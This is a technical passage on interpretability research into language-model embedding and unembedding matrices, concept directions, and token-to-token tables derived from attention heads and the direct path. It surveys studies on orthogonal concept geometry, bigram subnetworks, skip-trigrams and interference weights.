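Golechha and colleagues argue that the perpendicular patterns and the shapes arise trivially in high dimensions. They first argued this in a post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, in which they ran Park's code on made-up categories. The plots for these categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine", looked much like those for animals. "Joy" and "sadness" also appeared perpendicular, although opposites would be expected to point in opposite directions. In the longer version of the post, they found the same geometry in a random, untrained matrix.

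This orthogonality arises partly because a subcategory's words also belong to the parent category. For example, if three unrelated tokens have the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the parent's vector is their average, then the parent's vector is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). If the first token is a subcategory by itself, subtracting the parent's vector from its row leaves (⅔, −⅓, −⅓). The dot product of this difference with the parent's vector is 0, so the two are orthogonal even though the categories are arbitrary.

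The shapes are even weaker evidence. Almost any handful of categories will form the corners of a shape, because vectors in high dimensions rarely lie inside the convex hull of a few others.

Kiho Park, the lead author, replied to the first post that the plot of joy and sadness was made without estimating a vector for joy. With that vector included, the cosine similarity between the vectors for the two emotions was 0.22. The cosine between "sadness" and the difference of the two vectors was 0.68, so the rule for subcategories didn't hold for these emotions.

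As a control, Park's group also paired each category with a random parent. The cosine between the parent vector and the difference (category minus parent) was then far from zero. This is expected, because subtracting an unrelated parent vector of the same length gives a cosine of about −0.71. High dimension alone therefore doesn't produce the pattern.

Shuffled rows also gave cosines near zero as long as the parent's words included all of the subcategory's. The group then estimated each vector from an independently chosen 70% of its words, so the parent's sample no longer contained all of the subcategory's. The shuffled rows now gave cosines of around −0.2, while the real rows stayed near zero. A simple calculation with random perpendicular rows gives about −0.19 if the parent has three times as many words as the subcategory, so chance would explain the shuffled result but not the real one.

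The real rows must therefore contain something that random rows lack, most likely a component that all words in a category share. This component would appear in the average whichever words were sampled. It also explains why related categories such as mammals and birds have similar vectors in the real matrix but nearly perpendicular ones after shuffling. The evidence for shared components is good, but the remainder may be perpendicular only because vectors in a space this large usually are.

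### An explanation from word co-occurrence

Even a real arrangement doesn't have to exist because it helps the model. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive it from how often words appear near each other, as the theory of the circle of months does. They measured co-occurrence relative to chance and found that it falls off with the number of steps between two words in the WordNet tree, approximately as

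f(distance) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235 × distance).

One hierarchy divides "organism" into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". The value is 0.17 for "bird" and "fish", which are two steps apart, and 0.01 for "bird" and "tree", which are four steps apart.

Word2vec's dot products approximate these values. Its strongest direction for separating branches puts all the plants at one end and all the animals at the other, because it combines the differences between many pairs. With the fitted formula, this direction's eigenvalue, which measures its strength, is 2.71. The directions that separate "bird" from "fish" and "flower" from "tree" each have an eigenvalue of 1.80, so broad divisions rank above finer ones.

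Nava and Wyart looked for this order in the output rows of Gemma 2B, using up to 5,000 small trees for each starting word. The model's strongest directions matched the predicted ones much better than when the words were shuffled. Vectors built from the formula alone also reproduced Park's nearly perpendicular pattern, so no special mechanism is needed to create the arrangement, though the model may still use it. The theory covers word2vec, and nobody has yet extended it to transformer training.

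### When meaning appears during training

Papadimitriou and Prince also used the checkpoints of Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B to find when the two matrices begin to reflect meaning and grammar. At each checkpoint, they measured the distance between the rows of many pairs of words and tested whether pairs that are close in the matrix are also close by an outside standard, such as human similarity ratings or shared part of speech. They measured this agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of comparisons on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree.

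The distance measure compares how the coordinates are ranked in two rows, so it depends on the choice of axes. Cosine and Euclidean distance don't depend on that choice, and they gave nearly identical results for meaning.

| Kind of structure | When it forms in Pythia 12B |
|---|---|
| Similarity in meaning | Close to its final level within 10,000 of about 142,000 steps |
| Parts of speech and verb classes | Peaks early, then settles at a lower level |
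| Similar frequency rank | Grows gradually throughout training |

Structure that tracks word meaning formed equally early in OLMo, and in the output rows of both models. The pattern for grammar was less consistent, because the match with parts of speech kept rising in OLMo. Papadimitriou and Prince report that linguistic structure as a whole peaked around 15% of the way through training.

By the end of training, Pythia's rows reflected similarity, as between "car" and "truck", much more than relatedness, as between "car" and "road". The correlations were 0.56 for similarity and 0.21 for relatedness, compared with 0.59 and 0.50 in the older GloVe vectors. This fits training on next-token prediction, since "truck" can often replace "car" in a sentence, while "road" usually can't.

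Frequent words reached their final arrangement first, with the 100 most common well ahead of the next 100. But they had also had far more updates, and rare words changed faster per occurrence. Grammatical words such as "the" settled earlier than words such as "cat", but they are also more frequent, so the study can't separate the effect of word type from that of frequency.

The rows kept moving after the early peak. Between step 20,000 and the end of training, the pairs that came closest together were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals. Enough examples of both forms may not have appeared in training until then.

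### Whether different models agree

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* presents evidence from the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families that models often arrange their tokens similarly. For each family, the paper takes the same 20,000 tokens in every model, computes the cosine similarity of every pair within each model, and correlates these similarities between models.

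Most models in the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families agree closely, but the Gemma 2 models agree poorly with one another. In the untied Llama 3 models, the output matrices agree, but the correlations for the input matrices are low. Input rows keep more of their random starting values, which could explain part of the gap.

Models in a family share a tokenizer and probably much of their training text, so their agreement is weak evidence that models from different developers would agree. The shared direction and token frequency can also affect the raw cosines used in the test, so some of the agreement may reflect how common the tokens are rather than what they mean.

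The match is also useful inside the layers. Researchers can change a model's behaviour by adding a steering vector to the residual stream, for example to make the model prefer immediate rewards. In a further experiment, the paper fits a linear map between the output matrices of two models on 100,000 tokens and uses it to convert steering vectors from one model for use in the other. In most cases, converted vectors from Llama 3 1B and 3B had similar effects on the 8B model to vectors made for that model.

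### Ambiguous words, split words and spelling variants

A token has only one row, even if it has several meanings. Suppose "bank" had a financial sense at (4, 0) and a river sense at (0, 2), and three quarters of its uses were financial. Averaging over its uses would put its row at (3, 0.5), so the river sense would contribute little to its score on either axis. Training may not produce an exact average, but the one row still has to represent all the senses. The model's layers can then use context to distinguish them.

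The studies above give little direct evidence about ambiguous words. Nava and Wyart excluded them and left the problem for future work. In Gemma's second component, "plain" and "base" score as the opposite of vivid, which fits only some of their senses. A person rating "base" may be thinking of a military camp, so an ambiguous word can lower the correlation with human ratings even if its row is well trained.

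Words that span several tokens have no row of their own. Kozlowski and colleagues had to drop 59 of the survey's 360 words for this reason, and Park's method has the same limit. Names are the clearest case, because the separate rows for the pieces of "Babe Ruth" need not indicate a baseball player. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the vector at the name's last token in the middle layers, where attention has combined the pieces.

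Spelling variants give one word several rows, which are often close together. In GPT-2 medium, "BUT" is among the nearest neighbours of "But", and "east" and "Eastern" are among those of "East". Using the same form for both words in a pair of opposites helps keep the axis from partly measuring capitalization.

Close variants of a word can also make a test too easy. Park's word lists include plurals and capitalized forms. If "tiger" helps to define the vector for mammals and "Tiger" is among the test words, "Tiger" may score well because "tiger" was used to define the vector. Shuffling the rows doesn't control for this, because it also separates the variants. A stricter test would keep all forms of a word on the same side of the split.

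### Correlation, decoding and use

Three claims about a direction need different evidence. A direction correlates with a concept if scores along it tend to rise with the concept, as on the semantic axes. The concept is decodable if a rule based on the direction identifies the concept in words not used to find the direction. The model uses the direction if changing a vector along it changes the output in the expected way.

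Sakata and colleagues tested separately whether an item's parent in a hierarchy can be decoded from its vector and whether the model uses that information. For each level of the hierarchy, they fitted a linear map from an item's vector, such as Tokyo's, to its parent's, Japan's. They inverted the map to get a direction for each parent and tested the directions on branches they had not used for fitting. To measure decoding, they counted how often the best-matching direction belonged to the correct parent. To measure use, they subtracted the correct parent's direction, added another parent's, and counted how often the model came to prefer the new parent.

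| Subject | Llama 3.2 3B: decoded | Llama 3.2 3B: changed | Qwen3 14B: decoded | Qwen3 14B: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 76% | 63% | 76% | 55% |
| Research topics | 69% | 14% | 58% | 12% |
| People | 92% | 69% | 85% | 25% |
| Organizations | 96% | 75% | 90% | 46% |
| Organisms | 90% | 65% | 80% | 12% |

In Qwen3 14B, the directions identify the correct parent for 80% of organisms but change the model's answer for only 12%. When a change fails, the model may still use the concept through another direction that the method missed. The successes depend on the direction, because in Llama 3.1 8B the fitted changes worked 56% of the time, while random changes of the same size worked only 0.14% of the time.

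A map fitted on one subject often still identified parents in another subject in the same model, but it was much worse at changing the model's answers there. For some pairs of subjects, it almost never changed them.

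## Tables of token-to-token effects

Each row of W_E and W_U corresponds to a token, but the columns are coordinates with no meaning of their own. Multiplying the two matrices removes these coordinates and gives a V by V table in which every entry relates one token to another. An analyst can look up the entry for "Barack" and "Obama" without running the model. Putting a layer's weights between the two matrices gives further tables, which describe the layer's effect for each pair of tokens.

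### The direct path

The simplest table describes the direct path, which runs from W_E to W_U and skips every layer. If e_a is the input row of token a and u_b is the output row of token b, the entry is

D(a, b) = e_a · u_b.

In the toy model from the first section, the entries for the input "cat" are 1 for "the", 3 for "cat", 2 for "dog", 2 for "sat" and 3 for "ran". The final normalization then rescales all five by the same factor.

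In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, whose logits come from this table alone. The model knows only the current token, so the best it can do is learn how often each token follows it. Researchers call a pair of adjacent tokens a bigram. The loss is lowest when softmax returns the bigram frequencies, which requires

D(a, b) = log P(b | a) + a constant for each a,

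where P(b | a) is the share of occurrences of a that b follows. A real table can only approximate this, because its rank is at most d.

In a model with layers, the direct path still adds the same term to every prediction. But the layers also predict some of the bigrams, so the table tends to contain the ones they don't. According to Elhage and colleagues, these often seem to include pairs that no general rule of grammar explains, such as "Barack" and "Obama".

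### "New York" and "York New" in a tied model

In a tied model, the direct-path table is symmetric, so "York" gets the same score after "New" as "New" gets after "York", although only "New York" is common.

Suppose a model without normalization generated a long text from a symmetric table. The probability of b after a would be exp(D(a, b)) / Z_a, where Z_a is the sum of exp(D(a, k)) over all tokens k. In the long run, each token a would occur in proportion to Z_a, so a followed by b would occur in proportion to exp(D(a, b)). "York New" would therefore be as common as "New York".

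Folding the final gains into W_U doesn't break the symmetry, because each gain multiplies the same coordinate of both rows. Normalization can make the two scores differ in size, but only because the two input rows differ in length.

Like the logit lens in the early layers of a tied model, the direct path also tends to predict the input token again.

The layers have to make "York" score higher after "New" than "New" does after "York". Suppose the rows are (1, 0) for "New" and (0, 1) for "York", so the direct path gives a score of 0 in either order. A feed-forward unit that responds to the first coordinate and adds 3 to the second turns "New" into (1, 3), which gives "York" a score of 3. The unit doesn't respond to "York", so "New" still scores 0 after it.

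### Where real models store bigrams

In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) tested the direct path in trained models by setting all layer weights to zero. They measured surprisal, the negative log probability a model gives the actual next token, and correlated it with the surprisal of a bigram model.

They then looked for the layer weights that turn the two matrices into a good bigram predictor. For each weight, they trained a switch that keeps it or sets it to zero, with a penalty on the number of weights kept. They did not train the weights themselves.

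| Weights in use | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | GPT-2 small (retrained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.690 | 0.632 | 0.680 |
| Embedding and unembedding only | 0.305 | 0.628 | 0.680 |
| Both matrices and selected layer weights | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Both matrices and selected random weights | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.974 |

The direct path alone is far from a full bigram table in all three models. Adding about 10 million layer weights brings the correlation close to its best value, regardless of model size. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the layer weights give a correlation of 0.959. The first layer's feed-forward block contains the largest share of the selected weights.

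The last row of the table weakens this result. The search can build a bigram predictor even from layers with random weights, as long as the embedding and unembedding matrices are trained, so finding one doesn't prove that it formed during training. Deleting the selected weights from the full model gives better evidence. It made the model repeat one frequent token and raised the loss about as much as deleting a similar number of weights chosen for their importance to the model's predictions. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen weights had almost no effect.

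Chang and Bergen also found that a linear map fitted between the two matrices, with no layers, reaches correlations of 0.936 in Pythia 1B and 0.921 in GPT-2 small. The tuned lens fits such a map, so in the earliest layers it may show bigram predictions that the model has not yet made.

### The two tables of an attention head

An attention head scores the current position and every earlier one, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head then transforms the vectors at those positions and adds the weighted sum of the results to the residual stream at the current position.

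Two d by d matrices describe this. W_QK determines the scores and W_OV determines what the head adds. Combining them with the embedding and unembedding matrices gives two tables:

QK(b, a) = e_b · (W_QK e_a)

OV(a, c) = u_c · (W_OV e_a).

The QK table shows how strongly the current token b attends to an earlier token a. The OV table shows how much the logit of token c changes if the head puts all its attention on a.

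For example, a head might have a high QK entry for "in" attending to "keep", and an OV entry of 4 for the effect of "keep" on "mind". If the head puts half its attention on "keep", it adds 2 to the logit of "mind", which multiplies the probability of "mind" by about 7 relative to tokens the head doesn't affect. Elhage and colleagues call patterns like "keep … in mind" skip-trigrams, because they link three tokens and skip those between the first two.

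Splitting the pattern between two tables causes errors. If a head that learns "keep … in mind" also learns "keep … at bay", then "keep" has to make both "mind" and "bay" more likely, and both "in" and "at" have to attend to "keep". The head therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such "bugs" in the tables of their one-layer models.

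The tables describe the first layer most directly, because its heads take the rows of W_E as input. A later head's input also includes what earlier layers have added, so the same formula covers only part of it. Neither table includes the effect of position, and some heads mostly attend to the current or previous token, regardless of which token it is.

### How the tables form

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derive what the tables contain early in training. Their model has only attention layers, and each token has its own coordinate, so the weight matrices are already V by V tables. At the start, every token has a probability of about 1/V. The first updates to the output matrix therefore change the entry for a and b in proportion to

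P(a) (P(b | a) − 1/V),

where P(a) is the frequency of a. This is a bigram table in which common tokens have larger entries.

The OV tables combine two statistics: which tokens tend to occur earlier in the text, and which tokens can replace one another because similar tokens come before them. In children's stories, "pond" often occurs before "fish", so attending to "pond" should raise the logits of "fish" and of words that appear in similar places.

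Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model on such stories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. The cosine similarity between predicted and actual weights was at least 0.9 after 30 passes through the data and above 0.7 after 100, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. In Pythia 1.4B, which also has feed-forward blocks, the predictions matched well early in training except for the first layer's attention. The match then gradually weakened, so corpus statistics only partly explain the tables of a fully trained model.

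### Testing whether a head copies

Many heads in small models copy, meaning that attending to a token raises that token's logit. Some do this across different tokenizations. If a tokenizer has a single token for " Ralph" but splits "Ralph" at the start of a line into "R" and "alph", a head at "R" may attend to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

Elhage and colleagues look for copying with eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a table M is a combination of tokens v that the table only rescales, so that

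M v = λ v,

and the factor λ is its eigenvalue. If λ is positive, the combination raises its own logits. The combination could be all plural words, or the different capitalizations of one word. A random table should have as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many complex ones. In one of their one-layer models, 10 of 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, which matched what Elhage and colleagues saw when they inspected the tables.

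But positive eigenvalues don't guarantee that a head copies every token. In this invented OV table, both eigenvalues are positive (1 and 2), yet attending to "red" lowers the logit of "red" and raises that of "blue".

| Attended token | Effect on "red" | Effect on "blue" |
|---|---|---|
| red | −1 | 2 |
| blue | −3 | 4 |

The eigenvalues also depend on the arbitrary choice of whether to center W_U. Centering subtracts each row's average from the table and leaves the predictions unchanged, but in this example it changes the eigenvalues from 1 and 2 to 0 and 2. An analyst should therefore center W_U before the test.

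Elhage and colleagues treat the test as strong evidence of copying on average, but not as proof. It also helps to look at the diagonal of the table, which holds each token's effect on itself, or to count how often a token raises itself more than any other. In larger models, some heads copy only a property such as gender, number or tense, so the definition of copying is unclear.

### Working with tables too large to store

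With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. For GPT-OSS-120B, each would have 40 billion, and every attention head has two tables. Three methods make them manageable.

The table can be stored as a product of two smaller matrices, because an attention head typically passes information through only 64 or 128 dimensions. With 64 dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the two matrices hold 6.4 million numbers in total, and an analyst can compute any single row of the table from them. The copying test can be run on a 64 by 64 matrix, because the nonzero eigenvalues of a product AB are the same as those of BA.

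A program can find the largest entries in a table by computing a few thousand rows at a time and keeping only the highest so far. In a QK table, it should compare entries only within a row. Adding a constant to a row doesn't change how that token distributes its attention, so values in different rows have no common scale.

A random sample of entries shows how large a typical entry is, which is important because the extremes of a huge table always look impressive. If the 2.5 billion entries were independent draws from a normal distribution, the largest would still be about six standard deviations above the average.

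### Reading every weight as a list of tokens

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended this approach to all the weights of a transformer. Multiplying a feed-forward unit's input or output weights by the embedding matrix gives every token a score, and the highest-scoring tokens are used to describe the unit. For an attention head, the result is a list of token pairs.

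Dar and colleagues use the transpose of the embedding matrix to translate vectors that read from the residual stream into tokens. In principle, this requires an inverse of the matrix, so that translating a vector into tokens and back leaves it unchanged. But a person can read only the top few dozen tokens, and with the usual inverse, those tokens preserve the original vector poorly. In GPT-2 medium, the transpose worked better for such short lists.

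Dar and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 medium whose top token pairs concerned gender, geography or parts of words. They chose these by hand from 384 heads, so the examples show that readable heads exist but not how common they are. They also showed a random sample of feed-forward units, drawn only from the roughly 5% whose input and output lists overlapped by at least 15%.

In more systematic tests, they trained a small GPT-2 to judge film reviews and found that the changes in many of its weights translated into words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". They also used the vocabulary as a shared representation to connect the lower layers of one model to the top layers of another without training. This worked in only 3 of 11 attempts, which reached about 70% accuracy on film reviews. The other 8 did no better than the 50% expected by chance.

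### How well the lists predict behaviour

In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) tested OV tables on 20 relations in six models. They classified a head as implementing a relation, such as country to capital, if the capital was among the top tokens in the country's row for at least 15% of the pairs.

In Llama 3.1 8B, this score correlated at 0.85 with how often the head's output favoured the capital in a running model. For mapping a word to its last letter, the correlation was only 0.36 in context. Both measurements use the same unembedding matrix, so they don't show that later layers use the head's output.

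Removing heads is a stronger test. The table shows the accuracy of Pythia 12B before and after Elhelo and Geva removed the heads that scored highest for a relation.

| Task | All heads present | Relation's heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% |
| Year to following year | 92% | 0% | 87% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% |
| Copying | 100% | 68% | 100% |

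Removing the country-to-capital heads left accuracy on other relations unchanged at about 90%. Removing the heads for comparatives reduced that accuracy from 92% to 63%, so those heads also contribute to other relations.

To describe heads without choosing a relation in advance, Elhelo and Geva used GPT-4o to look for a pattern in each head's most prominent token pairs. It found a pattern in 60% to 96% of heads in the middle and upper layers of GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, but in 20% to 60% of heads in the early and last layers. In 80% of cases, people agreed with GPT-4o about whether a pattern existed.

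Elhelo and Geva also found two problems with Dar and colleagues' method of taking the largest entries of the whole table. Tokens whose rows have large norms dominate the list, and many entries can come from a single row. Elhelo and Geva instead select the tokens whose vectors the head lengthens most relative to their original length, then list the top entries in each of their rows. In GPT-2 XL, the two methods produced almost entirely different lists.

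Early heads may be hard to read because vectors in early layers don't yet resemble output rows, which is also why the logit lens often fails there. One remedy for the input side is to pass each embedding through the first feed-forward block before using it in the table. *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* (2024) reports that this gave better results, and uses it to identify a head that maps objects to broader categories. The remedy is also consistent with Chang and Bergen's finding that much of the conversion of current tokens into predictions happens in the first feed-forward block.

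A more serious problem arises when a component affects the output mainly through later layers, because multiplying its weights by W_U then shows only a side effect. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) calls such readings "illusory" and recommends multiplying by the later component's weights first. If a feed-forward block acts through an attention head in the next layer, the product should include that head's OV matrix. If the block instead changes where a later head attends, the analysis has to end at a QK table.

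### Whether one-layer models are lists of skip-trigrams

Elhage and colleagues describe a one-layer model without feed-forward blocks as a combination of bigrams and skip-trigrams that an analyst can read directly from the weights. The main objection is that such a model can do things that no list of skip-trigrams can, because the attention each token receives depends on the other tokens in the text.

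Consider a language with only four texts, ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The last letter depends on the combination of the first two. A list of skip-trigrams adds up separate contributions to the score of T over F, say f for the first letter and g for the second. The four texts require

f(A) + g(C) > 0, f(B) + g(D) > 0, f(A) + g(D) < 0 and f(B) + g(C) < 0.

Adding the first two conditions makes the sum of all four contributions positive, while adding the last two makes the same sum negative, so no list works. Two attention heads can solve the task:

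| Attended token | Head 1: attention score | Head 1: raises | Head 2: attention score | Head 2: raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very low | Nothing | Very high | Nothing |
| B | Very high | Nothing | Very low | Nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
| Q | Very low | Nothing | Very low | Nothing |

If the text begins with B, head 1 puts all its attention on B and adds nothing, and head 2 gives the answer. If it begins with A, the roles are reversed. The entry linking C to T in head 1 therefore has an effect only when B is absent. A head in a language model could be switched off in computer code the same way, if it attends to programming keywords and adds nothing when it does. An analyst who read the head's other entries one at a time would not see that the keywords switch it off.

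A *Framework* author replied that skip-trigrams were always meant as a way to talk about entries in the two tables, and that the QK table already contains the competition. The author compared it to a table of how strongly proteins bind to a target, which is correct even though a strong binder can block a weak one. The author also agreed that the example shows behaviour that was not obvious before.

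Both sides agree that the tables fully specify a one-layer attention-only model, apart from position and normalization, but that the model's behaviour isn't the sum of independent rules. They disagree more about whether to interpret weights without reference to the text the model sees. Critics of this approach argue that an entry's role depends on which tokens tend to occur together. Defenders reply that an account tied to ordinary text may fail on unusual text, where safety researchers most need it.

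### Large entries that do no useful work

Even a direct-path entry, which involves no attention, can mislead an analyst who ignores the training text. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 4,096 tokens and 256 dimensions. One of its tasks was to complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE after the token "IN". The largest direct-path entry from "IN" is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

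Such entries arise because many connections share few dimensions. Suppose five input tokens each have one correct successor, and the model has only two dimensions. It can space five directions evenly around a circle and give each input token and its successor the same direction. Each correct pair then scores 1, but each input token also scores 0.31 with two wrong successors. Turner and colleagues call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

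To study all the connections, they replaced the feed-forward block with 4,096 units that are easier to interpret, plus a term for the remaining error. They then multiplied out the tables between tokens, positions, units and logits. This expanded the model's 2.9 million parameters into 331 million table entries, which they judged by two measures.

**Effectiveness** is how much an entry changes the model's predictions. It approximates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the entry, as in Xu's test of singular directions. For an entry w that acts on the logit of one token, it is

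½ w² × average of s² p (1 − p),

where p is the probability of the output token and s is the strength of the source. On the direct path, s is 1 where the input token is present and 0 elsewhere. An entry of 3 for a token with a probability of 0.01% contributes 0.00045 at each such position, while an entry of 1 for a token with a probability of 30% contributes 0.105, more than 200 times as much.

**Helpfulness** is how much the loss rises on average when the entry is removed. At a position where the source is active, the change in loss is

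log(1 − p (1 − e^(−sw))) + sw if the token is the correct answer,

and only the logarithm if it isn't. With w = 2, s = 1 and p = 50%, removing the entry costs 1.43 when the token is correct and saves 0.57 when it is wrong. The entry is therefore helpful if the token is correct more than 28% of the time. A positive entry for a token that never comes next, such as "utions" after "IN", can only be harmful.

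The entry for "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the best entries from "IN" because other parts of the model push "utions" down. Sorting by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E", which correctly completes ACETYLCHOLINE, second.

The largest entries are sometimes helpful, as in one unit that responds to Chinese text, where they are for the full stop and for bytes that begin Chinese characters. But a unit that responds to the ends of French words has its largest entries for Arabic script. Across the model, helpful and harmful entries occur at every size. Nearly all of the most effective entries are helpful, while moderately effective ones are mixed.

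Removing the least effective 70% of entries raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. In a random sample of 7,765 entries, 47.6% were helpful on average, though many only slightly. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 2.4% of entries would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still about 8 million entries, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

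These numbers come from one tiny model, whose loss was still falling when training stopped. A larger or better-trained model may have a different share of interference weights. But the direct-path example doesn't use replacement units, so it doesn't depend on how well they describe the feed-forward block.

A large entry may therefore reflect a real connection, and an analyst should check it against text. For the direct path, the analyst can easily count how often the output token follows the input token in a public dataset. If it never does, a large positive entry is probably interference. For entries that act on logits, running the model on ordinary text gives the values of s and p needed to rank them by effectiveness. The other tables take more work to check, and Turner and colleagues say that their measures don't scale well to the largest models.

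The choice of filter also depends on the goal. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares filters on a toy model with a 128 by 128 table in which the intended connections are known. One filter recovered those connections best, but a different one gave the lowest loss, which was even lower than the unfiltered model's.

Training models in which most weights are zero can also prevent dense tables. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines a number-detecting unit in such a model, which has only nine nonzero input weights. Separate weights respond to numbers with one, two or three digits. Most weights in these models have a readable description, unlike those in ordinary models, and weights whose removal has a larger effect are easier to describe. The descriptions predict when a weight matters, but not what it computes.
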